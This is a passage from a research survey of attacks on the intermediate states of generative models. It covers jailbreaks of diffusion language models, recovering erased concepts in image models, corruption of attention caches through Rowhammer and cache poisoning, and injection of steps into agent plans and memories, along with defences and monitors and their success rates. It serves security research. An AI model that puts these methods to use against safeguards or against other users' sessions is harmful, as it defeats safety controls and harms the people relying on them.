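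A2D, a defense from Jeung and colleagues, blanks out a random share of the tokens in harmful answers. It trains the model to predict an end-of-text marker at every blank, so the model stops instead of completing the harmful text. The share ranges from almost none of the tokens to all of them, which covers every stage of denoising. The training data also includes safe answers with their original words, so that the model doesn't learn to stop everywhere. The defended models refused none of the harmless XSTest questions.

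Recovery Alignment, a training method from Yamabe and Sakuma, plants part of a harmful answer as their anchoring attack does, lets the model finish, and rewards it according to how safe and useful the result is. Training starts with small amounts of harmful text and gradually adds more. When training started with large amounts, the model didn't learn to recover. With too much harmful text, it learned to earn rewards with meaningless answers.

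The table shows the attack success rates on LLaDA-8B with and without each defence.

| Defence | Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | DIJA | 82.9% | 1.3% |
| A2D | Forced opening | 69.6% | 1.9% |
| A2D | TrajHijack | 76.1% | 89.9% |
| Recovery Alignment | DIJA | 92.0% | 35.7% |
| Recovery Alignment | Anchoring at step 1 | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery Alignment | Anchoring at step 16 | 88.7% | 8.3% |
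| Recovery Alignment | Anchoring at step 32 | 96.7% | 50.7% |
| Recovery Alignment | GCG on the first prediction | 58.0% | 11.3% |

The two teams measured different success rates for DIJA on the undefended model, so their results with a defence aren't directly comparable. Still, A2D stopped DIJA almost completely, while DIJA still worked on about a third of requests against Recovery Alignment.

Recovery Alignment depended on training from partly harmful drafts. When Yamabe and Sakuma ran the same training from blank rows only, anchoring at step 16 still succeeded 76.7% of the time. The full method also reduced the success rate of Crescendo, which works through ordinary conversation, from 81.3% to 45.0%. Any successful attack produces harmful words partway through the run, so a model that has learned to recover has more chances to stop.

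Recovery becomes much harder once a quarter of the answer is harmful. By step 32, the planted words may make a safe and coherent answer impossible. The defence was also weaker on MMaDA, which had little prior safety training. Anchoring at step 16 still succeeded on 34.3% of requests to that model.

LLaDA's average score on eleven tests of general ability barely changed (52.2% before and 52.6% after), though its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. None of the eleven tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

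### Does A2D make TrajHijack worse?

Singh's result for A2D is surprising because the defence almost completely stops other attacks that insert text. Singh's explanation is that an ordinary refusal continues past the 20 positions that TrajHijack clears. The remaining words conflict with the inserted phrase and sometimes cause the model to return to refusing. A model trained with A2D stops silently, so it leaves no such words.

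Some of the evidence fits this poorly. Singh's example refusal is only nine words long, so most or all of it would fall within the cleared positions. And when Jeung and colleagues forced an opening from the first step, the row contained no refusal words, yet A2D held the success rate to 1.9%. If a lack of leftover refusal words were enough to defeat A2D, that attack should have worked too.

The result may instead reflect how Singh trained or tested the A2D model. Singh trained a new copy using the published code but doesn't report whether that copy resisted DIJA. It also isn't clear which phrase Singh used to attack it, and the success rate on undefended LLaDA ranged from about 21% to 95% depending on the phrase. If Singh used the generic phrase, the right comparison would be 95.0%, and A2D would have helped slightly.

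A good test would start by running DIJA and an ordinary forced opening on Singh's copy of A2D to confirm that the defence works, then use the same phrase for both the defended and the undefended model. To test the explanation, a researcher could add refusal words after position 20 in the A2D model's row, which should lower the success rate, and clear every committed token in the undefended model's row, which should raise it.

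Singh didn't test TrajHijack against Recovery Alignment. That defence trains the model on rows with scattered harmful words, while TrajHijack leaves an agreeing phrase followed by blanks and any other words the model had already committed to. The training might still help against TrajHijack, but the anchoring results don't establish that.

### Steering and monitoring the run

Other defences work during generation and leave the weights unchanged. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, compare the unfinished answer at each step with a collection of unsafe texts. They then push the model's predictions away from what those texts would suggest:

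p_safe = p + β(p − p_unsafe)

Here p is the model's probability for a word, p_unsafe is the average from the unsafe texts, weighted toward the closest matches, and β grows as the answer becomes more like those texts. For example, if p is 0.30, p_unsafe is 0.80 and β is 0.2, the new probability is 0.30 + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.80) = 0.20.

A collection of 500–1,000 texts is enough to get most of the benefit. The correction applies only for a set period at the start of the run, because it can damage the text if it goes on too long. An attacker who changed the row after that period would face the undefended model. The correction also can't remove a word the attacker has already planted.

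A defence that can turn committed words back into blanks avoids that limitation. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines this with steering, and tracks whether risky words remain risky over later steps. Erasing committed words also makes TrajHijack possible, so whether it is safe depends on who controls it.

DiffuGuard uses the model's internal representations to detect risk and guide corrections. Li et al. (2026) report that it reduced the average success rate of six jailbreak methods on four diffusion models from 47.9% to 14.7%. Its detector checks for signs that someone has altered the starting row, so it works much better against some attacks than others.

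Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, tested DiffuGuard's detector alongside three signals of their own. They measured how likely each was to rate a random attack higher than a random harmless request, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DiffuGuard's detector scored 1.00 on attacks that put text and blanks in the starting row, but about 0.50 on other attacks, including anchoring.

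Bach and colleagues' first signal compares the probabilities of refusal words and agreeing words before the model has filled any blanks. On LLaDA, it scored 0.94 for anchoring, because the reading comes before the attacker changes anything. It scored only 0.17 for DIJA, because the outline suppresses the usual signs of a coming refusal. The other two signals measure how quickly the model's predictions change during the run. All three together scored 0.87 for DIJA and 0.96 for anchoring at step 8.

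When the researchers also weakened one of the attacks, it avoided detection, but the model then produced only fragments with no useful harmful content. They didn't test TrajHijack or an attacker who optimises directly against the signals. The first signal should respond to TrajHijack as it does to anchoring, because both attacks leave the request and the starting row unchanged.

Singh tested two checks designed to detect TrajHijack. The simpler one raises an alarm if the number of blanks ever increases. It caught only 7 of 50 attacks, because the inserted phrase fills most of the positions the attacker has just cleared. Singh attributes this check to DiffuGuard, but Bach and colleagues say DiffuGuard's detector compares internal representations, so the result is weak evidence about DiffuGuard.

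The second check records the model's top predictions before each step and raises an alarm if more than half of the opening positions later differ from those predictions. It caught all 50 attacks with no false alarms, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. The check would probably miss anchoring at an early step, which plants only one or a few words at scattered positions.

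### Who can change the unfinished answer?

LLaDA and Dream are open-weight models, so anyone who runs them can change the row of tokens at any step and leave out defences that run during generation. Only defences trained into the model, such as A2D or Recovery Alignment, can hinder this tampering.

Ordinary customers can read Mercury 2's row during denoising, through a setting that streams the unfinished text. TrajHijack has to erase words in the row and write new ones, which this setting doesn't let customers do. Singh describes the setting as evidence that commercial services offer the access the attack needs, but doesn't demonstrate any way to write to Mercury 2's row.

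Reading the intermediate states wouldn't let an attacker redirect the run, but it could still help them. It would show when the model starts to refuse, and might reveal harmful words that a later filter would have removed from the final answer.

Customers have more influence over the starting row. Ma and colleagues note that commercial diffusion models already let customers supply a structure with slots for the model to fill, which resembles the outlines in their attack. The researchers tested the attack on publicly available models, so it is unclear how well the commercial services would resist it.

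A service that accepted any mixture of words and blanks as the model's unfinished answer would give customers nearly full write access. A customer could take a refusal, blank out its opening, add an agreeing phrase and send the result back as a new request. The model would then continue from much the same mixture of words and blanks as in TrajHijack, without anyone having interrupted a run.

A provider can prevent this by letting customers fix only the format of an answer, or by checking the text around the blanks before the run starts. The server can protect a run already under way by keeping a separate copy of the committed tokens and comparing it with the row before each step. That would catch even a single planted word, unless the attacker could also change the copy.

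## Do safeguards in image diffusion models survive a chosen noise state?

Unlike a masked diffusion language model, an image diffusion model starts from random noise and changes the whole picture slightly at every step. Someone who chooses that noise, or swaps in an unfinished picture partway through, can sometimes get an image that the model's safeguards should prevent.

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three main parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, a denoiser that works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder that expands the result into a full image. The intermediate state is the compressed picture, a list of 16,384 numbers. It starts as pure noise (s₀) and becomes a finished picture (s₅₀) after a typical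 run of 50 steps.

At each step, the denoiser estimates how much of the state is noise. It does this once with the prompt x and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the software exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(s, ∅) + w [ε(s, x) − ε(s, ∅)]

The weight w is often 7.5, which makes the picture follow the prompt closely. The software then removes some of the estimated noise and repeats the process.

### Erasing a concept or steering away from it

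Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as nudity, a celebrity or an artist's style. *ESD*, an early method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), trains the model so that its estimate for a concept c matches

ε(s, ∅) − η [ε(s, c) − ε(s, ∅)]

The estimates in this formula come from the original model, and η sets the strength. Because of the minus sign, naming the concept in a prompt now pushes the picture away from it. But the formula covers only prompts that name the concept, so it doesn't specify what the model should do with an empty prompt.

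Steering leaves the weights alone and corrects the estimate at each step. A method called safe latent diffusion subtracts a term based on a description h of unsafe content:

ε̂_safe = ε̂ − γ [ε(s, h) − ε(s, ∅)]

The correction γ takes effect only when the run is heading towards that content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction more precise. Its method finds the affected parts of the picture and pushes each towards a safe alternative, such as a clothed person instead of a naked one.

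### Running the sampler backwards

Some samplers add fresh randomness at every step. A deterministic sampler doesn't, so the same noise and prompt always produce the same picture. Each of its steps has the form

sₜ₊₁ = aₜsₜ + bₜε(sₜ, x)

where aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers. Inversion starts with a finished picture and solves for the earlier states:

sₜ = [sₜ₊₁ − bₜε(sₜ, x)] / aₜ

The unknown state sₜ appears on both sides of the equation. Standard inversion replaces sₜ on the right with sₜ₊₁, which is similar, but the small errors add up over many steps.

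Xiang, Zhang and colleagues made this more accurate in *TINA* (March 2026) and used it against concept erasure. At each step, their attack adjusts its guess for sₜ until the two sides nearly agree. It uses an empty prompt throughout, so it never triggers the model's trained response to the concept's name. The attacker then runs the same erased model forwards from the resulting noise, again with an empty prompt.

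The researchers tested twelve erasure methods, each on the concepts it was designed to remove. Classifiers detected nudity in 71–98% of the regenerated pictures, Van Gogh's style in 44–80%, and a tench (a fish) in 68–78%. TINA's advantage over text-based attacks was largest against STEREO, an erasure method trained to resist adversarial prompts. TINA recovered the tench 72% of the time, while text-based attacks recovered it at most 2% of the time. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) also found that erased models suppressed a concept when given simple prompts but produced it from inverted noise.

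### Did the attacker supply the picture?

TINA needs a picture of the concept and returns nearly the same picture, so it gives attackers little they didn't already have. The attack matters mainly as evidence that the model still retains the concept, but that evidence is uncertain. The starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it could hold the whole picture in scrambled form. The model might then be unscrambling the attacker's data without retaining anything about the concept.

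Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tried to address this by checking whether the noise was unusual. They inverted pictures of six concepts using models from nine erasure methods. The noise was often about as probable as the noise for ordinary photographs. But the model draws its starting noise from a standard normal distribution, under which the probability of a state depends only on its overall size:

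−log p(s) = ½‖s‖² + constant

A noise state with a picture hidden in its pattern can therefore be just as probable as one without.

The same researchers also cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the shuffled image on a model from which the concept of churches had been erased. The model partly reconstructed the image, though less accurately and from less probable noise. Some of what inversion recovers evidently doesn't depend on whether the model has the concept.

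*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) ran a stronger test by applying TINA to an untrained denoiser with random weights. TINA still recovered Taylor Swift's face in 88% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 60%. The table shows the Van Gogh results for this network and several others, using both TINA and TINA+, a corrected version of the attack.

| Model | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 76% |
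| Erased with ESD | 70% | 60% |
| Erased with AdvUnlearn | 70% | 68% |
| Erased with STEREO | 44% | 46% |
| Random weights | 60% | 0% |

TINA succeeded more often on the random network than on STEREO, so its success rates alone can't show that an erased model retains the concept.

The correction uses the size of the state. In an ordinary run, the average squared size should be

α‖s₅₀‖² + (1 − α) × 16,384

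where α falls from 1 for a finished picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. On the random network, the states that TINA found were far too small. TINA+ penalises states well below the expected size, and starts the inversion from a slightly noised copy of the picture. This brought the success rate on the random network down to 0% for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift. On models with the concept erased, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style in 46–74% of cases, depending on the method, and Taylor Swift's face in 94% of cases with STEREO.

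These results are much better evidence that knowledge remains. But the researchers designed the penalty after seeing how the random network behaved, so the network's 0% score is partly a result of that design. A random network also lacks far more than the erased concept. An erased model can still draw faces, fish and brushstrokes, and these general skills might be enough to rebuild a particular picture.

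The nudity figures also depend heavily on the classifier. TINA+ scored 97% against STEREO with NudeNet, a standard nudity detector. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter judge that looked for recognisable explicit nudity, and measured 47.5% on STEREO and 42.4% on the original model.

### Restarting from an unfinished picture

An attacker can also change the state later in the run. Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues argued in *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024) that erasure often only separates a concept from its prompt. Their attack started from a partly completed run. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran a broader test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), using ten objects, such as churches and parachutes, and three artists' styles.

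They ran the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then used an erased model to finish the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. For comparison, it recognised the concept in 78% of the original model's pictures. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the erased model should still be able to draw.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
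|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE: edits the layers that read the prompt | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x: retrains those layers | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE: edits those layers repeatedly | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u: retrains the denoiser more broadly | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO: trains against adversarial prompts | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector: learns the concept, then reverses the change | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
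| Gradient ascent: makes the concept less likely | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

After five steps, the state is still mostly noise, but it may already contain the rough layout of the picture. If that layout were enough to produce the concept, all the erased models should have completed it. Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors almost never did, which suggests that those erased with UCE, ESD and RECE supplied much of the concept themselves.

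General damage to the model is probably not the whole explanation for gradient ascent's resistance. Gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing other things, but STEREO did almost the same amount of damage, and its model completed the concept much more often after ten steps.

This experiment is more useful as a test than as an attack, because anyone who can run the original model for ten steps can usually run it until the picture is finished.

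### What would show that knowledge remains?

The clearest control would be a model trained from scratch without any pictures of the concept. If TINA+ recovered the concept much more often from an erased model than from the control, the difference would have to come from what the erased model had learned. Training a large image model for this would be expensive, but researchers could use a small one.

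PixArt, a model with a different architecture, may already offer an easier control. Xiang and colleagues wanted to test it on pictures of tench, but even the original version couldn't draw one, so they switched to parachutes, which TINA+ recovered in 84% of cases after erasure. Running TINA+ on PixArt with pictures of tench would help show whether it can "recover" something the model never learned. A low score would be more informative than a high one, because PixArt may have learned what a tench looks like even though it can't draw one on request.

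Researchers could also hide part of a picture and judge only what the model adds. Lu and colleagues had models with a concept erased fill in missing areas, and a classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the results. But the classifier saw the whole picture, including the real part, so that figure is weak evidence of what the models added.

The best answer to the objection is a test that uses no picture. Lu and colleagues gave models with an erased concept an ordinary prompt and added extra random noise to the state after each step. The recognition rate rose from about 4% to 31% for ESD-x and 22% for UCE, but reached only 3% for gradient ascent and 1% for STEREO. The added noise carried no information about the concept, so the model must have supplied the concept's appearance.

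The method repeated each run and kept the picture that best matched the concept, which accounts for some of the increase. Ordinary random samplers also reached 17–21% with ESD-x and UCE. The deterministic sampler may therefore have made these two erasure methods look more effective than they were.

### Training a model to resist chosen noise

VisualErase, an October 2026 defence from Xiang and colleagues, trains the model on the noise states that inversion exploits. For each picture of the concept being erased, the researchers make a matching picture without it, such as a realistic version of a Van Gogh landscape. They add noise to the original and train the model to turn the noisy picture into the edited one, both with the original prompt and with an empty prompt.

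This reduced TINA+'s success rate to 0% for Van Gogh and nudity, and 6% for Taylor Swift. Without the training with an empty prompt, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. The gap in earlier methods therefore seems to come largely from training only on prompts that name the concept.

The quality of ordinary pictures changed little. Their FID score, a standard measure where lower is better, went from 14.0 to between 13.8 and 15.5, depending on the concept.

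A model that turns noised Van Gogh pictures into realistic ones may still recognise his style and have learned to avoid it. Retraining the model could help show whether this is the case. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) fine-tunes erased models to strengthen any remaining response to the concept. None of the seven attacks in the VisualErase experiments retrained the model.

### Who can choose the noise?

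TINA and TINA+ need access to the model's weights, so they mainly suit people who run the model themselves. Erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 does little to stop these people, because anyone can download the original model. Erasure is more useful when a developer releases only the erased version.

Steering gives even less protection against someone running the model locally, who can delete the correction from the sampling software or set γ to zero. Other defences that run during generation are also easy to leave out. Lu and colleagues explain that this weakness led researchers to try changing the weights instead.

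Customers of a hosted service usually provide a prompt and perhaps a seed, a number from which the server generates the noise. Choosing a seed doesn't let them set the noise to any state they want. Many services also let customers upload a picture. The server adds some noise to it, then denoises it with a new prompt. This gives customers some control over an intermediate state, but they need a suitable picture.

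Steering might also fail if a service accepted customers' own noise. The method from Kil and colleagues activates when the prompt's effect, ε(s, x) − ε(s, ∅), points in a similar direction to that of an unsafe description. If the prompt is empty, its effect is zero, so the safeguard would presumably never activate. Kil and colleagues tested the method on harmful prompts, where this problem doesn't arise. A filter that checks the finished picture would still work, because it doesn't depend on the prompt or the starting noise.

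## What can an attacker do by changing the server's attention cache?

A language model's server stores a conversation as text, which users and filters can read, and as an attention cache, the numbers that the model uses in place of the earlier text when it writes the next word. If an attacker changes only the cache, the text stays the same, but the model continues from context that no longer matches it.

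### What the cache stores

In each layer of the model, every token has a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. When the model processes a new token, it computes a query q, compares it with the key kⱼ of each earlier token, and takes a weighted average of the values vⱼ:

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. An earlier token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what the token contributes. The cache holds these keys and values, which don't change as the answer grows. The model never checks them against the text.

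After the first layer, a token's key and value also depend on all the tokens before it, so the same sentence has different cached numbers in different conversations.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, divides the cache into fixed-size blocks, often of 16 tokens. A block table records which block of memory holds each part of a request. Servers also save work by reusing blocks between requests. With prefix reuse, a request can use a stored block only if all its text up to the end of that block is identical. A newer method, position-independent reuse, lets the server reuse a passage's blocks wherever the passage appears, even if different text comes before it.

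The attacks below start with those that need the most access.

### Overwriting the cache directly

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* describes History Swapping, an attack that requires write access to the cache, either in storage or as it moves between pieces of hardware. The researchers asked four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to explain espresso extraction, and partway through each answer replaced the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache with cached numbers from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

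Overwriting every layer changed the topic in 64 configurations, while overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never did. The researchers tested 324 configurations, and the design implies that every layer was overwritten in 108 of them, so the attack worked in about 59% of those.

In the successful attacks, some models immediately switched to writing about stars and stayed there, some switched but later returned to coffee, and some kept writing about coffee for a long time before switching. In other runs, the text became repetitive or incoherent. Overwriting more of the cache didn't reliably work better. In one comparison with Qwen3-8B, replacing 25% of the cache led to a switch about 800 tokens later, replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space, and replacing 75% caused an immediate switch.

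Even after that immediate switch, the model finished with a summary table about espresso. The oldest quarter of the cache was still genuine, and it may have preserved an early plan to include the table.

The researchers ran the models themselves and tested only one pair of harmless topics. They didn't attack a serving system or try to get past a refusal.

### Corrupting the stored numbers

*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called malicious token injection. The attack adds random noise to cached keys, sets them to zero or rotates them, but inserts no tokens despite its name. Altering the keys changes how much weight later tokens give to earlier ones.

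Changing the cache mainly makes the model's answers worse. On questions whose answers appear in a given passage, a standard accuracy score fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. Classifying the sentiment of a sentence was less affected, though accuracy still fell by more than 23%. The researchers made these changes in their own software, and the results don't show that an attacker could steer the model to a chosen answer.

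An attacker can change a model's answer by flipping a single bit of one cached value, as Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues show in *CacheTrap* (2025). They first search for a suitable bit in a public model with the same architecture as the target, so they don't need the target's weights. They look at the last token of the prompt, in the layers that change the activations most, and pick out value entries that are large across many inputs. They then flip a bit in each of these entries and record which answer the model gives.

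One flipped bit can have such a large effect because, in the 16-bit format used here, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can make a small number 65,536 times larger. That number can then dominate the average in the formula above.

The researchers tested five models, each fine-tuned on four multiple-choice or classification tasks. The right flip made the model choose the attacker's answer at least 97% of the time. The attack doesn't change the weights, so accuracy without the flip stayed the same. But each task had only a few possible answers, so the experiment doesn't show that one flip could produce a whole paragraph of the attacker's choice.

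To flip the bit in a real machine, an attacker could use Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The program has to run on the same hardware as the model. Al Nahian and colleagues report using Rowhammer on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor to force each of four answers every time. However, they give the position of only one repeatable flip, and it isn't in the exponent bit they say the attack used. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes CacheTrap's hardware work only as a separate reproduction of an earlier bit-flip benchmark. The physical attack therefore needs independent confirmation.

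### Pointing one customer's request at another's cache

BlockJack changes an entry in the block table rather than the cached numbers themselves. Suppose an attacker's question about flu is in block 7 and another customer's question about lung cancer is in block 5. In binary, 7 is 111 and 5 is 101, so flipping one bit can point the attacker's request at the other customer's block.

When Wang, Boy and colleagues redirected a request in this way, the reply to the attacker discussed treatment for Stage 2 lung cancer. This exposed the victim's private information but didn't change the victim's own answer.

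Changing the victim's entry has the opposite effect, because the model then uses the attacker's text when answering the victim. In one test, the victim described crushing chest pain, a numb arm and cold sweats, while the attacker described mild chest pain after food and stress. The normal reply was to seek medical attention immediately. The altered reply suggested the pain might be related to food and stress and no longer treated it as an emergency.

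Most of these experiments simulated the fault by writing a new number into vLLM's block table. All seven models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, leaked private information. In 248 medical scenarios, 5.2–41.1% of the altered replies recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the victim's question. The rate depended on the model and on which of five AI judges rated the replies. Simulated faults also worked on two other serving programs, SGLang and Sonar.

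The researchers then used Rowhammer against an unmodified release of vLLM that runs on ordinary processors, with a 1-billion-parameter model and memory known to be vulnerable. They ran ten 90-minute campaigns for each attack. Private information leaked in three of ten, and the victim's answer changed in eight of ten.

These were real hardware faults in a real serving program, but the researchers paused the server while they hammered the memory and used privileged software to place the block table in a vulnerable location. A placement method that an attacker could use without this software succeeded in only 36 of 302 attempts. The researchers didn't carry out the physical attack on a graphics processor. On a server that has already used all its blocks, an attacker may be unable to predict whose data a fault will reach.

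### Poisoning a passage that others will reuse

HijackKV, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, requires only ordinary requests. But it works only if the server uses position-independent reuse and shares the cache between customers. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a passage that other customers are likely to send, such as a company's answers to common questions.
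2. Using a local copy of a model, the attacker searches for a short string of tokens that will influence how the model processes the passage.
3. The attacker sends that string followed by the passage. The server computes the passage's keys and values with the string in context, then stores them under the passage's text.
4. Another customer sends the same passage. The server finds a match and reuses the poisoned numbers, although the attacker's string isn't in this customer's request.

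Prefix reuse prevents this attack, because a match would require the victim's request to contain the attacker's string too.

Servers that reuse passages often recompute 10–20% of the reused tokens to keep answers accurate. With 10% recomputation, three models with about 8 billion parameters gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 75–100% of questions, depending on the model, the questions and the recomputation method. A string optimised on Llama-3.1-8B changed at least 72% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers, but only 35–38% to the one the attacker wanted.

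All these tests ran offline, and the researchers assumed that the poisoned version would enter the cache. On a live server, the cache may already hold a clean copy of a popular passage, and the server may delete a rare passage before anyone reuses it. The attack is therefore most practical for moderately popular passages.

Some experimental systems save the cache from past reasoning to help with similar questions. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack on such a system through its chat interface. The attacker gets the model to write misleading reasoning, then a more ordinary response with the wrong answer. The system discards the misleading reasoning but keeps the response's cache, which still carries the reasoning's influence.

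On programming tasks, the attack succeeded 40–77% of the time when the victim asked the same question as the attacker, and 16–46% of the time when the system retrieved poisoned caches for related tasks. The rate was 20–24% on multiple-choice science questions, but guessing could produce a similar rate because each question has four options.

A filter designed to detect prompt injections flagged only 1% of the stored responses. This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because the filter looks for injected instructions and these responses contained wrong answers. A filter that checked correctness might do better. The researchers filled the retrieval system with poisoned caches offline, so they didn't demonstrate the whole attack against a live service.

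### Which defences stop which attacks?

The table shows what each defence should stop by itself.

| Defence | Cost | Should stop | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate server for each customer | Less sharing of work; not measured | BlockJack and HijackKV between customers | Direct overwriting, CacheTrap, attacks by colleagues who share a server |
| Checking the block table against a second copy | Some delay; not measured | BlockJack | Direct overwriting, CacheTrap, HijackKV |
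| Error-correcting memory | Up to 12% less memory bandwidth, 3–10% slower | Most single-bit faults | Direct overwriting, HijackKV, some Rowhammer attacks |
| Reusing only identical prefixes | Fewer chances to reuse the cache | HijackKV and poisoned reasoning caches | Direct overwriting, CacheTrap, BlockJack |
| Recomputing 80% of reused tokens | About 3.5 times the cost of recomputing 20% | Most HijackKV attacks | Direct overwriting, CacheTrap, BlockJack |

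After Wang, Boy and colleagues reported BlockJack, the developers of vLLM and Sonar wrote patches that check the block table. Both patches rejected every corrupted entry in the researchers' tests. The patches can't detect HijackKV, because its table entries are correct.

Recomputation has to cover most of the reused text to be effective. With half the reused tokens recomputed, HijackKV still produced the chosen answer for 31–49% of questions on Llama-3.1-8B. Recomputing 80% of them, selected by combining two existing methods, reduced this to 11.5%, but recomputing so much removes most of the benefit of reuse. An attacker can also account for recomputation when searching for the string, which raised success by up to 19%.

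Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest refusing to reuse a passage if its stored keys and values differ too much from recomputed ones. The threshold may be hard to set, because they found that changing the preceding text altered keys by about 50% and values by about 25% even without an attack. These differences also affect honest users. Reuse without recomputation reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 73% to 58%, so stricter matching can improve answers as well as security.

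Stricter matching depends on the server correctly recognising identical text. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) made later requests reuse an attacker's cache by exploiting collisions, in which different inputs produce the same lookup key. Serving programs such as vLLM have since added countermeasures. A lookup key that is much harder to forge defends against collisions but not against HijackKV, because in HijackKV the text really does match.

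There is little evidence that defences needing less computation work. Hossain and colleagues tried clearing the cache periodically, randomly hiding parts of it and smoothing out sudden changes. Running times were 0.69 to 1.08 times normal, and accuracy stayed the same. But the mild attack in that test didn't reduce accuracy even without a defence, so the test isn't evidence that any of the three helps.

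A server could also attach a cryptographic tag to each stored block, as providers do with encrypted reasoning. If the tag covered both the conversation and the numbers, the server could detect a swapped or corrupted block when it next checked the tag. The tag wouldn't reveal HijackKV's poisoned numbers, because the server computed them itself. To catch those, the server would have to screen all the text that influenced a block before storing it, including text it later discards. Zhu and colleagues recommend this for saved reasoning, but they didn't test it and expect it to make moderation more expensive.

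## How are an agent's plans, notes and memories corrupted?

An agent's intermediate state is mostly ordinary text, kept in files and databases that can outlast a conversation by months. This gives attackers more places to tamper with it and more time for the tampering to take effect.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices. The agent writes a plan, then calls a tool to search the user's email, and the harness adds the result to the model's context. The model may also keep working notes in a scratchpad, and the harness may replace older turns with a summary. After the task, the software may save useful facts, such as a supplier's bank account, in long-term memory. The plan, tool results, notes and summaries usually last for one task or conversation, while long-term memory carries over to later ones.

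Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe long-term memory with two operations. Before session t, the software uses the request xₜ to retrieve some of the stored memories M. Afterwards, it updates the memory with a record τₜ of what happened:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), then Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here cₜ is the retrieved text, ρ is the retrieval method and U is the method for writing memories. One hostile entry in M can affect every later session in which ρ retrieves it. If the agent acts on the entry, the record of that session may lead U to store the entry's instruction again in different words.

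An ordinary prompt injection in an email might make the agent leak one invoice. But if the agent saves the email's instruction as a user preference, it may leak every later invoice too. By then the email is no longer in the context, and the instruction looks like the agent's own note about the user.

Attackers can edit an agent's stored plans, notes and memories directly, or they can get the agent to record hostile text. Direct editing is possible if the agent stores them unprotected on the user's device, or with a cloud company that attackers have broken into. For the other method, attackers need only a way to get text to the agent, such as a chat message, an email or a web page.

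### Rewriting a web agent's plan

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested direct tampering on two web-browsing agents, both running mainly on GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses one step at a time, based on the user's goal and a record of its earlier steps. Agent-E has a planner that lists subtasks and a separate component that carries them out. Agent-E keeps nothing between sessions, so the researchers added steps to its current plan, an attack they call plan injection.

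The attacks tested used steps unrelated to the user's task, steps on the same topic, or chains in which each step seemed to follow from the one before. For a recipe search, a chain might have the agent find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to choose the closest, and send the address to the attacker's site.

Agent-E's planner compares progress with the user's request after each subtask, and this stopped inserted steps that were unrelated to the request from ever leaking private data. Steps on the same topic still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and chains 53.3%. Same-topic steps changed the agent's answers to opinion questions 94.7% of the time but its answers to factual questions only 18.7% of the time, probably because the agent could check a false claim against what it found online.

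The researchers then tried to steal private data during 45 other web tasks. Without defences, prompt injection and plan injection both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Marking web text as untrusted data and adding safety instructions made prompt injection succeed far less often, but chained attacks still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. Browser-use has no separate plan, so the researchers altered its memory instead. The defence marked text coming in from the web, but not text already in the agent's state.

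In this test, another model wrote each injection after reading the agent's progress. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can both read and write the agent's state.

### From a Discord message to a redirected payment

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, found that an ElizaOS agent kept its history with all users and apps in one database. They used this to redirect a payment as follows:

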